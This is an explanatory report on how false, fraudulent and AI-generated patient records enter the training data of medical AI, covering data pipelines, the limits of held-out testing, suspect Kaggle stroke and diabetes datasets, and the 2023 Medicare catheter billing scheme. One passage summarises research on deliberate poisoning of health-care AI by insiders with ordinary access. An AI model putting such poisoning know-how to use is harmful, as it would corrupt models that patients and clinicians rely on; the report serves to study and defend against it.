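# False and AI-Generated Patient Records in the Training Data of Medical AI

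## How patient records become training data

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) covers programs that read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease, draft clinical notes or answer medical questions. Nearly all of them learn from existing records, which together make up a model's training corpus. Some of these records do not truthfully describe a patient or a medical fact. A person may have invented or altered them, or exaggerated them to raise a payment, or an earlier AI system may have written them. Contamination means the presence of such records, whatever the motive.

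In 2024, 71% of US non-federal acute-care hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems, according to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Radiology accounts for more than three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 medical algorithms that regulators have approved, according to *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026).

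Very few of the patient records used to train medical AI were created for that purpose. Hospitals keep charts so that the next doctor knows what happened, and they send bills to get paid. The decision about whether a record is good enough to train a model comes later, and is usually made by people who work elsewhere and never met the patient.

### One visit, three records

Suppose a man comes to an American hospital with chest pain and a cough. He has a CT scan, a doctor examines him, and he goes home with a prescription. The scan goes to the hospital's image archive, and a radiologist reads it and writes a report. The doctor's note goes into the hospital's electronic health record (EHR) for him, with his test results and the doctor's orders. The billing office then sends his insurer a claim, which is a bill listing coded diagnoses, services and supplies.

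At this stage, clinicians check the record against the patient. The doctor has listened to the patient's chest, and the radiologist has the images on a screen. Either can make a mistake or lie, but no other stage routinely includes this comparison.

An insurance claim is already one step removed from the care it bills for. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on it. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) describes how software checks claims in the traditional form of the programme. The software confirms that the claim is complete and that the patient is enrolled, and compares the claim with earlier ones to catch duplicates. For doctors' and outpatient services, it then applies more than 4.5 million rules about codes that do not belong together or quantities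 that make no sense. One rule blocks a bill for trimming 13 toenails, but a bill for ten would pass that rule even if nobody had trimmed them.

Medicare's contractors must pay a claim within 30 days or owe interest if it has no errors or omissions and needs no further investigation. They handled more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023, so it seems unlikely that anyone could read the chart behind each one. Reviewers open charts only in targeted reviews and audits, many of which focus on services with a high risk of unnecessary use, such as spinal surgery or non-emergency ambulance rides. Even these audits can miss a false claim if the chart is also false, because the auditor checks the claim against the chart.

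### Extraction, identifiers and pooling

Later, sometimes years later, engineers copy the records from the systems that store them and convert them into a format a model can process. A scan becomes a three-dimensional grid of brightness values. A chart or a claims history becomes a list of tokens in date order. A token is a small unit such as one diagnosis code, one drug or one word.

Before researchers see the data, the data holder removes names and other identifying details. This protects patients, but it also removes the information someone would need to trace a doubtful record and check it. For example, *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised hospital data that Japanese law forbids anyone to restore to its original state, so the researchers cannot find a patient to ask about a diagnosis that looks odd.

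The corpus builder then pools records from many institutions. Epic, an American company that sells record software to hospitals, runs one of the largest pools, called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cosmos links each patient's records across 310 health systems and removes duplicates. Automated checks look for gaps and irregularities, and Epic sends the results back to the hospitals. For their model, the team kept only adults who had at least two face-to-face encounters within two years, and dropped cancelled appointments and administrative placeholders.

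These filters make sense for a model that needs long histories, but they select for the amount of documentation. They would admit an invented patient with many invented visits and exclude a real patient who came once. Waxler and colleagues filtered lightly on purpose, to keep the data close to everyday record-keeping, and they list errors in documentation and clinical practice among the model's limitations.

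Harsy and colleagues gathered 3,271,454 scan volumes from hospitals, research cohorts and public datasets, kept 2,158,570, and published a count for every filter. They excluded most of the rest because of the file's type or geometry. For example, 458,754 volumes came from time-resolved or similar four-dimensional series, and 229,693 had fewer than ten slices along some axis. They removed another 99,716 after software that recognises body parts flagged reconstruction failures and implausible anatomy.

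People reviewed the volumes at one point, after a program had scored how far each one deviated from the bulk of the collection. The team inspected the high scorers by hand and discarded 25,456 volumes, of which 9,110 were not scans of humans. This check caught real problems, but only among scans the program had scored as unusual, so the team would probably never have seen a competent forgery with ordinary anatomy. The team notes that defining universally harmful data "remains an open question".

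### Pretraining, labels and fine-tuning

Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through the whole corpus without anyone supplying answers. Developers hide part of each record and have the model guess it. Aratake and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens in each patient's history at random. Harsy and colleagues hid parts of scans and had the model reconstruct them. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their model predict the next event in an insurance history from all earlier events. After each guess, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the recorded value a little more probable next time.

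So pretraining scores the model's predictions against the record itself. If the chest-pain patient's claim lists a heart attack he did not have, "heart attack" still counts as the right answer.

The corpora at this stage are very large:

| Corpus | Kind of record | Size of the pool | Part used for pretraining | Model developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos | EHR | Over 300 million patients, 16.3 billion encounters (August 2025) | Nine-tenths of a 118-million-patient subset | Waxler and colleagues |
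| MarketScan | Insurance claims | 43.8 billion records, over 200 million enrollees | 118 million enrollee records | Ma and colleagues |
| Human Radiome Project | CT, MRI and PET scans | 3.27 million volumes | 2.16 million volumes | Harsy and colleagues |

Cosmos has since grown to 20.4 billion encounters, according to Epic's *About Cosmos* page (2026). Collections of free-text notes can be much smaller. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) uses one with 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients from 192 practices, which is still about a billion tokens.

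Fine-tuning is the second stage, in which developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for one purpose. In medicine, this data often comes from one of the three typical settings listed in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026): a particular hospital, disease area or clinical workflow. Ma and colleagues used 100,000 records for this stage, less than a thousandth of their pretraining corpus. Averaged over 1,208 diseases, the model's AUC rose from 61.8% to 75.6%. The AUC is roughly the chance that the model ranks a patient who later gets a diagnosis above a comparable one who doesn't, so 50% is no better than guessing.

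Fine-tuning of this kind needs labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. In most of these projects, nobody writes them by hand. Aratake and colleagues counted a patient as a case of hypertension if the code for hypertension appeared in the data within the following year. Waxler and colleagues likewise built their disease definitions mostly from diagnosis codes, and concede that such features "do not always correspond directly to how events transpired in the real world". Imaging is a partial exception, since specialists annotate many of the smaller datasets by hand. A radiologist outlining a tumour may well notice that a scan looks wrong, but the job is to mark the image, and the radiologist has no patient to compare it with.

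Developers can build many products from one pretrained model, which makes errors in pretraining more serious. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that defects in such a model might spread to everything developers build on it. The warning is based on how the models are made and comes without measurements. Every fine-tuned version starts from the same weights, so it can inherit their defects.

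### Four sources of false records

The most familiar source of false patient records is payment fraud. Some people bill for services that never took place, as in the urinary catheter scheme examined by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Others record a more serious diagnosis than the facts support. They are after insurers' money, and any effect on a model is a by-product they may never have considered.

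Research data can be false through carelessness or dishonesty. A team might collect images from the internet, lose track of where they came from and post them as a dataset of patients, or a researcher under pressure might invent patients. Other groups then download the files and merge them into bigger collections, so the same file can easily end up in several datasets. Harsy and colleagues had to remove 88,477 volumes from their pool because the same scans were also in the datasets they planned to use for testing.

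Clinicians also enter AI-written content into patient records in good faith. According to figures that He and colleagues cite, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their clinical workflows by 2024, where it drafts reports and discharge summaries. A tired doctor may sign a draft that mentions an examination nobody performed. Unless the hospital has marked the text as machine-written, it looks like any other note in the chart.

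Deliberate poisoning differs from all of these because the attacker plants or alters records in order to change what a model learns. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues describe who might do this and why, using constructed scenarios that they label "not documented incidents". The attackers in these scenarios are people with ordinary access, such as radiology technicians, documentation staff and research coordinators. Their motives include sabotage, ideology and harming a rival health system, as well as financial gain, so poisoning can overlap with fraud. The paper also argues that privacy law would make such a campaign harder to spot, because it limits comparisons across patients and institutions.

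The differences between these people matter greatly to a prosecutor. Suppose again that the claim for the man with chest pain lists a heart attack. If a clerk picked the wrong line from a menu, Medicare has made an improper payment and can seek repayment. If the clinic's owner told the clerk to pick it, that is fraud, which MedPAC defines by intentional deception or misrepresentation, and the Justice Department can bring a case. Medicare estimated that 6.55% of its traditional payments in fiscal year 2025, about $28.8 billion, were improper, but most of the errors were insufficient documentation, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of fraud or the number of false records.

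The training algorithm receives the same code in both cases. How much it adjusts the weights depends on the tokens in the record and the model's current predictions, not on why somebody typed the code.

The motive behind a false record can still matter indirectly, because it can affect the pattern of errors. Accidental errors tend to be scattered, while fraud concentrates on billing codes that pay well, and someone poisoning the data would choose records to fit a target. A model can learn regular errors much more easily than scattered ones. But innocent habits can produce equally regular errors, such as when a note template fills in a normal examination by default, and the model would learn those just as well.

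### Why a held-out test can miss them

The standard check on a trained model is the held-out test. Developers set some records aside before training, then compare the model's predictions on those records with the labels. Waxler and colleagues reserved a random tenth of their patients, Aratake and colleagues did the same, and Ma and colleagues kept back a million enrollees for their prediction tests. The method works well for detecting memorisation, because a model that had only memorised its training records would do badly on patients who weren't in them.

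Randomly splitting patient records into training and test sets gives both sets the same faults. If a group of clinics regularly records heart failure in patients who don't have it, some of those patients will land in each set. The model learns to predict heart failure for similar patients at those clinics, and its predictions on the test set match the false labels, so they count as correct. A model that recognised that these patients had healthy hearts would score lower.

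Scattered errors in the records lower the model's score somewhat because the model can't predict them. A harder task would also lower the score, so developers have no particular reason to suspect the records.

Ma and colleagues advise that, where the codes for related diseases overlap, readers should take the scores as measuring how well the model tells apart "diagnoses as recorded in claims". They also name billing incentives as a possible source of systematic bias. They ran a further test on diagnoses from 2023 onwards, later than anything in the training corpus. This is a stricter test of whether the model keeps working over time, but it does not guard against a coding habit that continued into 2023, because the labels still come from claims.

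Testing a model on records from another source is a better check. Ma and colleagues tried their model on patient records from Stanford and Yale New Haven Health, and its average AUC for the same diseases was 2.8 and 5.9 percentage points lower, respectively, than on the insurance data. The team attributes the drops to hospital patients being sicker and to differences in how hospital records capture and time events. The test can't separate these causes from false records, so the drops are not evidence of false claims. An equal score would not have shown that the data was accurate either, because American hospitals work under many of the same billing rules, and a habit they all share would appear in the records of each. Finding such a habit would require checking a sample of the labels against the charts or with the patients, which is difficult once identifiers have been removed.

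## Two public datasets of unknown origin and the 125 studies built on them

Developers who train on Cosmos or MarketScan cannot question the patients, but they know who assembled the data and roughly how. Many smaller projects start with a file from a public website, which may come with no record of its origin. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for data on clinical prediction models, which estimate a person's risk of having or developing a disease. He found such files on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a dataset, but could not work out where they had come from.

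Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated two of these files, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. They found 125 published studies that had built prediction models from the two datasets, one more than in their February 2026 preprint, and concluded that nobody could verify either dataset as authentic.

Both are plain tables in which each row is supposed to be a person. The stroke table has 5,110 rows and 12 columns. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, one of the many papers that use it, lists the columns, which include age, gender, occupation, smoking status, body mass index (BMI), average blood glucose and whether the person has had a stroke. The diabetes table has 100,000 rows.

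### Nine items on provenance

TRIPOD, first published in 2015, is a checklist of the minimum that researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) by Collins, Moons and colleagues updated it to cover machine learning. Gary Collins also co-wrote the Kaggle study, for which the team selected the nine checklist items that concern provenance.

Both datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the reporting criteria, according to QUT (2026). A physician and an AI researcher discuss most of these criteria in an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*. Researchers should report the source of the data, the dates when collection began and ended, the setting, and who the participants were. They should also define the outcome, explain the size of the study, and describe any quality checks and how they handled missing values.

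A model can be useless if some of these items, such as the dates, are missing. The stroke table records each person's glucose level and whether they had a stroke, but gives no date for either. Blood glucose often rises in the hours after a stroke, so if the glucose measurements were taken afterwards, a model could learn to recognise the after-effects of a stroke and be no good at predicting one.

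A score of zero is unusual. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* applied the same checklist to 36 studies, and nearly all of them reported their data sources, dates, settings and eligibility rules.

The checklist doesn't stop authors from inventing an origin, though. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, collected the origins that different papers had given for the stroke data. Its article *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers, electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey, or prestigious organisations including the World Health Organization (WHO). One file can't have come from all of these sources. Adrian Barnett, the QUT statistician who supervises Gibson and co-wrote the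 study, thinks most of these authors are "clearly lying". Some may just have been careless. The description that circulates with the table opens with a WHO figure on stroke deaths, which a hurried author could have mistaken for a credit.

### Signs of fabrication in the numbers

The team also found thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Gibson told Retraction Watch that anybody doing basic checks would have seen that the data did not look real.

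Real clinical data has gaps because the people who record it are busy treating patients. A clinic without a working scale records no weights, and doctors order blood tests only for patients who seem to need them. So a table of 100,000 people with hardly a blank cell is strange, though it doesn't prove fabrication. Somebody may have deleted every incomplete row or filled the blanks with estimates before uploading the file. But as the hosts of Code & Cure point out, the people without a recorded weight may come mostly from clinics in poor neighbourhoods, and deleting them changes the population that the model learns from.

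Duplicates are also ambiguous, because hospital systems sometimes export the same record twice, and two different people can have identical rows in a table with few columns and coarse values. Most of the duplicates are presumably in the diabetes table, since the stroke table is too small to contain many thousands of them.

If the duplicates are true copies, they undermine the held-out test. A random split will put one copy in the training set and another in the test set, so the model's score will include patients it was trained on. This problem is taught to beginners. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) describes a teaching study whose designers deliberately added duplicated rows to the Kaggle stroke table as a flaw, along with a column on survival after the stroke that reveals the answer.

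The two blood-sugar columns in the diabetes table are harder to explain. One gives glucose at the moment of the test, and the other gives HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Code & Cure describes the preprint's finding that each column contains only 18 distinct values across 100,000 people. Laboratories usually report HbA1c to one decimal place, which allows about a hundred values between 4% and 14%.

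Heavy rounding could reduce a hundred values to 18. But the two measures were also only weakly related, and rounding would barely affect that. Somebody whose blood sugar has been high for three months will usually also have a high reading on the day. A weak link is roughly what one would expect if software had filled in the two columns mostly independently, and of all the oddities it seems the hardest to explain by data cleaning.

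If software did generate the rows, a model trained on them has learned that software's rules, and testing it on held-out rows would not expose this. Testing it on real patients would be better, and shouldn't be difficult for anyone with access to hospital records, since hospitals already record most of the information in the columns. Gibson and colleagues studied the data and the papers but did not measure how accurate the models are on real patients.

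### How reuse made the data look accepted

Kaggle gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, and Barnett suspects that some of them list these on their CVs. The podcast's hosts saw a download count of about 290,000. A researcher under pressure to publish can mistake a count that high for a recommendation.

Gibson and Barnett used PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, to raise their concerns about one of the papers, published in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Its corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset, and called it "a commonly accepted resource". The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not document where the data came from or whether it was accurate. The 25 articles could not establish either, because their authors had all downloaded the same file and collected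 no data themselves.

Gibson and colleagues found the models cited in 86 review articles. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the data behind each study. Ten of the studies reviewed in *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* used data from Kaggle, while three used electronic health records. If several of the ten used the same dataset, their agreement is very weak evidence for their findings.

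Reviewers can avoid counting repeated runs on one dataset as independent confirmation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* did this by recording whether each study had its own group of patients or had reused a public benchmark.

Copies of the data can also look more credible than the original. In January 2026, a *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) appeared on Mendeley Data, a repository for research data, with a DOI, the type of permanent identifier journals give articles. Its description has the same wording as *Stroke prediction dataset*, a copy on another site that names Kaggle as the source, including a misspelling of "relevant" in the same place. The Mendeley dataset appears to be the Kaggle table with "clinical" added to the title.

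*A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into 143,960 "patient records". The dataset's description names Kaggle as the source, but someone who later trains on a subset of the merged file may never read that description.

In early July 2026, a new preprint defended its choice of the stroke table by calling it "widely adopted" and citing more than 100 research articles that had used it. That figure came from Barnett's work on why nobody should trust the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

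### Claims of clinical use

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that using synthetic data on the site is "entirely legitimate", that these datasets are for benchmarking and development, not medical decisions, and that the two tables do not break the terms of service. Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe their own data. When Gibson complained to Kaggle directly, a representative said that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, and added that it was unclear what response he wanted.

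Kaggle has a point about benchmarking. A student can learn to clean a table or compare two algorithms even if the rows don't all come from real patients, and the teaching study with the planted duplicates is a good example. One of the two tables came with a notice restricting it to educational use. Researchers can also use imperfect public data while being open about its flaws. *A Compensatory-Topology and Relay-Gating Graph Network for multimodal stroke rehabilitation assessment* lists what a different public dataset lacks, including a verifiable ethics approval number and a detailed account of recruitment, and uses the dataset only as a benchmark.

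Most of the 125 studies did more than benchmark algorithms. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Most of the flagged papers had no ethics statement. Despite its title, *Benchmarking Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithms for the Early Prediction of Stroke*, a January 2026 preprint, treats the rows as a clinical cohort and runs a decision curve analysis on them. That method weighs the patients a model would correctly send for treatment against those it would send needlessly. Because the rows may not describe real patients, the result has no clear meaning.

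Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three models, though it seems to consist largely of the developers' own statements. Retraction Watch describes one article whose authors said that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. The first is only a plan. Three could be an overcount, because authors willing to invent a source for their data might also exaggerate their model's success, or just as easily an undercount, because a clinic that adopts a published model has no duty to tell anyone.

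Another 11 models had been made into computer or phone tools with a user interface, including two stroke risk calculators that were still open to the public in July 2026. One model also appears in a medical device patent that, according to Retraction Watch, belongs to Caltech and USC. This is weaker evidence of use, since patents cite earlier work for many reasons. The team found no citations in policy documents.

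### Celebrity photographs as stroke patients

Fabrication is strongly suspected in the two tables and certain in a third Kaggle dataset, which contains facial images. Its creator described it as 1,024 images of "different patients", and researchers used it as pictures of people who had had a stroke. Barnett and Gibson found Sylvester Stallone in it, once as Rambo and once on the red carpet, as well as George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig. Several of them appeared more than once. They also found infants and children.

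Many of the other pictures showed Bell's palsy, which is a more serious error than including celebrities. Bell's palsy is a weakness of the facial nerve that makes one side of the face droop, much as a stroke can, and most people recover from it. A doctor who sees a drooping face has to tell the two apart quickly, because a stroke may need emergency treatment. A model trained on these images learns to classify Bell's palsy as a stroke, and testing it on held-out images from the same dataset would count the mistake as correct.

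In December 2025 *Scientific Reports* published a model trained partly on this dataset, which its authors intended for detecting strokes in real time.

Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it online. He then ran reverse image searches and matched four of the photographs, several of them apparently of a minor, to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal, which doesn't allow reuse without written permission, complained to Kaggle, and by July 2026 the dataset was no longer on the site. Barnett told Retraction Watch that he would use copyright complaints again.

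The removal did little to help people who had already downloaded the images. The dataset's page now returns an error with no explanation, and Kaggle did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how users learn of a removal. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the same images. Removing the original page also makes it harder to check what data a study used. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* advises anyone using Kaggle data to keep the downloaded file, the access date and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents).

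Something very similar had already happened in autism research. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes how a developer gathered unverified pictures of children from autism-related websites and put them on Kaggle for training a model to detect autism. By December 2025, over 90 papers had used the images, and a reviewer's objection had led to investigations and at least ten retractions. Dominy contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, whose full-time staff validate new data before adding it, and reports a proposal that journals accept only studies that use datasets from a register of validated datasets.

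### Retractions so far

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles that used the stroke or diabetes table, according to QUT, and no later count seems to be available. *Scientific Reports* retracted at least five of the seven. On 29 June it also retracted the facial-image paper, which is presumably not one of the seven because it used different data.

Other publishers have moved more slowly. In May, Elsevier, with nine of the flagged papers, and MDPI, with 11, told Retraction Watch only that they were investigating or would investigate. Barnett and Gibson want an expression of concern, a journal's formal warning to readers, on all the papers. They also want the online calculators taken down until someone can confirm the source of the data, and both tables removed from Kaggle. The stroke table was still online after the July retractions, and researchers were still training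 models on it.

Retracting a paper does not withdraw a model that is already installed, and reviews that cite the paper stay the same unless they are revised.

Nobody has publicly established who made the two tables, or whether they contain altered real records, the output of a program, or a mixture of both. A user named fedesoriano uploaded the stroke table but may not have created it.

The scale of the problem is also unknown. Gibson and Barnett chose two datasets that were popular and looked suspicious, so their findings don't show how common the problem is among the hundreds of thousands of others on Kaggle. Barnett's team has planned an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether he and Gibson "were just unlucky", as he told Retraction Watch, but does not appear to have published any results yet. Gibson has described a follow-up study that starts with prediction models and counts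 how many rely on data of unknown provenance.

No one has identified a patient harmed by one of these models, but such harm would be hard to detect. A person given a falsely low score by an online stroke calculator might skip a check-up and have a stroke years later, and neither the patient nor the doctor would have much reason to connect the stroke to the score.

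## The 2023 catheter claims: false bills inside Medicare's data

In 2023, several billion dollars' worth of bills for urinary catheters that patients never received entered Medicare's claims data. This happened even though the claims are better documented than the two Kaggle tables, whose creators are unknown. Each Medicare bill for equipment identifies a patient and a supplier, and a federal agency keeps the files.

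### How the scheme worked

The fullest public account is a Justice Department announcement that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, republished as *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). It consists of allegations against 19 defendants in an investigation called Operation Gold Rush.

According to prosecutors, organisers abroad bought dozens of medical supply companies across the United States through straw owners, people who hold a company on someone else's behalf. The Spokesman-Review reports that these companies were already enrolled with Medicare, so the buyers did not need to enrol new ones. The group used the stolen identities and confidential medical details of more than a million Americans to bill Medicare rapidly for catheters and other equipment.

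The claims also needed doctors' orders. The group used the names of more than 7,000 doctors without their knowledge, according to Hot Air's *Investigation Uncovers Massive Medicare Fraud* (2025), a blog post relaying officials' statements. The post also reports that the claims covered more than a billion catheters, starting in late 2022. Spread evenly over a million patients, that would be about a thousand each, a plausible number for someone who needs several a day. With a real patient, a real doctor and an enrolled supplier on each claim, the automated checks that MedPAC describes would have found little to flag.

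CMS later determined that the patients had not received the catheters (HFMA, *New rules have program integrity implications for Medicare, Medicaid stakeholders*, 2024).

The amounts that the group billed and the amounts that it received are very different:

| Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| $10.6 billion | Claims sent to Medicare for catheters and other equipment |
| About $4.45 billion | Payments that Medicare was due to make on them |
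| About $41 million | Payments from Medicare that reached the group |
| About $900 million | Payments by supplemental insurers, which cover costs that Medicare leaves to patients |
| About $27.7 million | Proceeds seized by June 2025 |

Medicare paid about 0.4% of what the group billed, which is a success at preventing fraudulent payments. But a claim stays in Medicare's data even when its payment is stopped, so a model trained on that data still learns from it.

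### Who noticed the spike

Two billing codes account for most of the suspect catheter claims in 2023. A4352 is for a catheter with a curved tip, and A4353 is for a catheter packed with the supplies for inserting it. Between 2022 and 2023, claims rose by 163% for the first and by more than 5,000% for the second, according to Medicare's final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

Provider groups including the American Hospital Association reported that spending on the two codes rose from $153 million in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS addresses unusual catheter spending*. Fierce Healthcare gives a lower 2023 figure of $2.1 billion, from a trade association's earlier analysis. Claims that arrived late might explain the gap. Calling either amount "spending" is misleading, because CMS had suspended payment on almost all of the suspicious claims.

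Suppliers billed Medicare for urinary catheters in the names of about 50,000 patients in earlier years and more than 450,000 in 2023, according to BenefitsPRO (2024). Seven suppliers went from billing for 14 patients to billing for more than 400,000 in two years.

CMS says it detected the increase in early 2023, stopped the payments and began investigating. It has since revoked the Medicare enrolment of the 15 biggest billers of suspicious catheter claims. The Justice Department credits its own data analysts and their partners. Many accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that Medicare rewards for keeping costs down, also say they reported the bills after seeing them in their patients' data.

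CMS probably noticed the false bills first, but it said little about them publicly. When the ACOs' trade association went public in February 2024, the head of Medicare's anti-fraud centre declined to say whether the agency was investigating. An outside user of the 2023 data would have had no official warning for most of that time.

### How false bills changed other people's budgets

The ACOs cared because Medicare uses claims to calculate what they gain or owe, as well as to pay suppliers. Its Shared Savings Program adds up all the traditional Medicare spending on each group's patients and compares the total with a benchmark, an estimate of what their care should have cost. A group whose total is below its benchmark can keep part of the difference, and some groups must repay part of any excess. In early 2024 the programme had 480 ACOs, responsible for 10.8 million patients.

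A group with a benchmark of $12,000 per patient that spends $11,800 has saved $200 per patient. If false catheter bills add an average of $300, the group appears to have overspent by $100, even though its doctors ordered none of the catheters and it cannot refuse the claims. Suspending the payments didn't change this, because under the programme's rules suspended amounts still count as payable.

Groups with few affected patients stood to gain. Medicare updates each group's benchmark partly by the growth in regional and national spending, which the false bills inflated. These groups would have had higher benchmarks and looked thriftier than they were. The error would also have affected later benchmarks, because 2023 is one of the years Medicare uses to calculate them for groups that start new agreements in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

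### Medicare's rule for excluding the codes

CMS published its remedy on 27 September 2024. The rule removes all payments for A4352 and A4353 on equipment claims from the programme's 2023 calculations, whichever supplier sent the bill. CMS accepted that this would also remove payments for genuine claims because the two codes made up less than 0.1% of traditional Medicare spending in every year from 2016 to 2022, against nearly 1% in 2023. It also wanted to avoid naming suspect suppliers while investigations might be under way.

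To qualify for exclusion, a code's billing must be "significant, anomalous, and highly suspect". CMS defines this as a large increase in a code's claims or dollars that affects a region or the country, departs unexpectedly from past trends, and has no clear explanation in policy, supply or demand. The increase must also be big enough to make the programme's payments seriously inaccurate. These criteria apply to total billing and don't require proof that any particular claim is false.

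Several other codes did not meet this test. One commenter had reported anomalous billing for A4351, a third catheter code, but claims for it had risen by only about 16%, and CMS left it in. CMS also left in skin substitutes, products for covering wounds that heal badly, because it could attribute their growth to new products and differences in local coverage rules.

Excluding the codes made little difference to most ACOs. CMS estimated from preliminary data that leaving them in would have changed the result by no more than 0.05% of benchmark for 56% of ACOs, and by no more than 0.15% for 83%. But one ACO would have lost 2.4% of its benchmark, and another would have gained 1.5%. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out across all ACOs, so someone who checked only the programme's total might have concluded that the data was fine.

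### Whether the research files were corrected

The rule corrected the calculation of ACO spending but left the suspect claims in the data. Two commenters had asked CMS to flag these claims in the monthly files it sends to ACOs rather than delete them. CMS replied that the payment amounts would stay in those files. It promised to tell each ACO how much was removed from its spending, but it did not promise to flag the claims.

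Researchers and developers get their data another way. ResDAC's *Original Medicare (Fee-for-Service) Durable Medical Equipment* describes the file of equipment claims they can request, which has annual data from 1999 to 2024. Each claim can include diagnoses, billing codes, dates, charges, payments and the supplier's number. The description doesn't mention a correction for 2023.

The best indirect evidence that the 2023 claims are still in the research data comes from the actuarial firm Milliman, which examined a complete set of Medicare equipment claims made available for research. It found that spending on A4352 surged again in the third quarter of 2025, to above the 2023 levels. By September, three organisations accounted for almost 95% of national billing for the code. The comparison with 2023 suggests that the earlier claims weren't removed, but Milliman doesn't say so directly. It calls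 for further investigation before anyone treats the new surge as suspect.

No public source settles whether CMS removed, flagged or kept the false 2023 claims in the files it supplies to researchers and developers. They are probably still there, because CMS seems to correct the data one use at a time. It made a separate correction for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, when it announced payment rates for those plans in April 2026. CMS subtracted $3.6 billion of suspended equipment claims from the 2023 spending data and $2.3 billion from the 2024 data. More than 95% of the two adjustments came from the two catheter codes and A5057, a code for an ostomy pouch.

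A developer who knows about the scheme can clean the data without waiting for CMS. Removing all 2023 claims under both codes is simple, but it also removes the claims of people who really use catheters. Removing only the suppliers with implausible growth is more precise, but the developer has to judge how much growth is implausible. Neither step would clean the records of the supplemental insurers, which paid about $900 million on these claims and presumably have them in their databases as ordinary paid bills.

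### An illustrative example: predicting bladder disease

The example below uses approximate patient counts from BenefitsPRO, but the disease rates are invented. It shows mistakes a model could learn from uncorrected claims, though no real model is known to have made them.

Suppose that 50,000 people used catheters in 2023 and that suppliers billed for another 400,000 who didn't. A developer trains a model on the 2023 claims to predict which patients' doctors will record a diagnosis of urinary retention (the inability to empty the bladder) in 2024. Assume that 90% of the people who used catheters will have that diagnosis, and 5% of the 400,000 who didn't.

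In a normal year, 90% of people with a catheter claim would have the diagnosis. In the 2023 data, only 65,000 of the 450,000 people with a claim have it, or about 14%. Of those 65,000, 45,000 are real catheter users and 20,000 are not. The model learns that a catheter claim is weak evidence of bladder disease, so it may underestimate the risk for people who depend on catheters.

The opposite error occurs if the developer also takes diagnoses from equipment claims. A supplier inventing a catheter order would presumably add a diagnosis to justify it. If the supplier bills for the same 400,000 people again the next year, nearly all 450,000 will count as having the disease. The model then learns to predict bladder disease for anyone with a catheter claim, including people with healthy bladders. A held-out test would count these predictions as correct.

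Testing the model on claims from an earlier year, such as 2021, would probably expose both errors, but testing on 2025 claims might not if the surge that Milliman found also turns out to be false billing.

The false claims could skew a model's cost predictions in some regions. In about a tenth of the country's hospital referral regions, areas drawn around major hospitals, the two codes made up at least 2% of all billing in 2023. In the worst-affected region, they added more than 5 percentage points to billing per person. A model that used location to predict 2023 costs could easily overestimate them by about 5% there, even for patients whose identities were never stolen.

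CMS uses its own cost model to adjust payments to Medicare Advantage insurers for how sick their members are. A CMS fact sheet (2026) describes a proposal to refit the model on diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, instead of data from 2018 and 2019. CMS did not adopt the change for 2027. It is unclear whether CMS had removed the suspended equipment claims from the data for that model.

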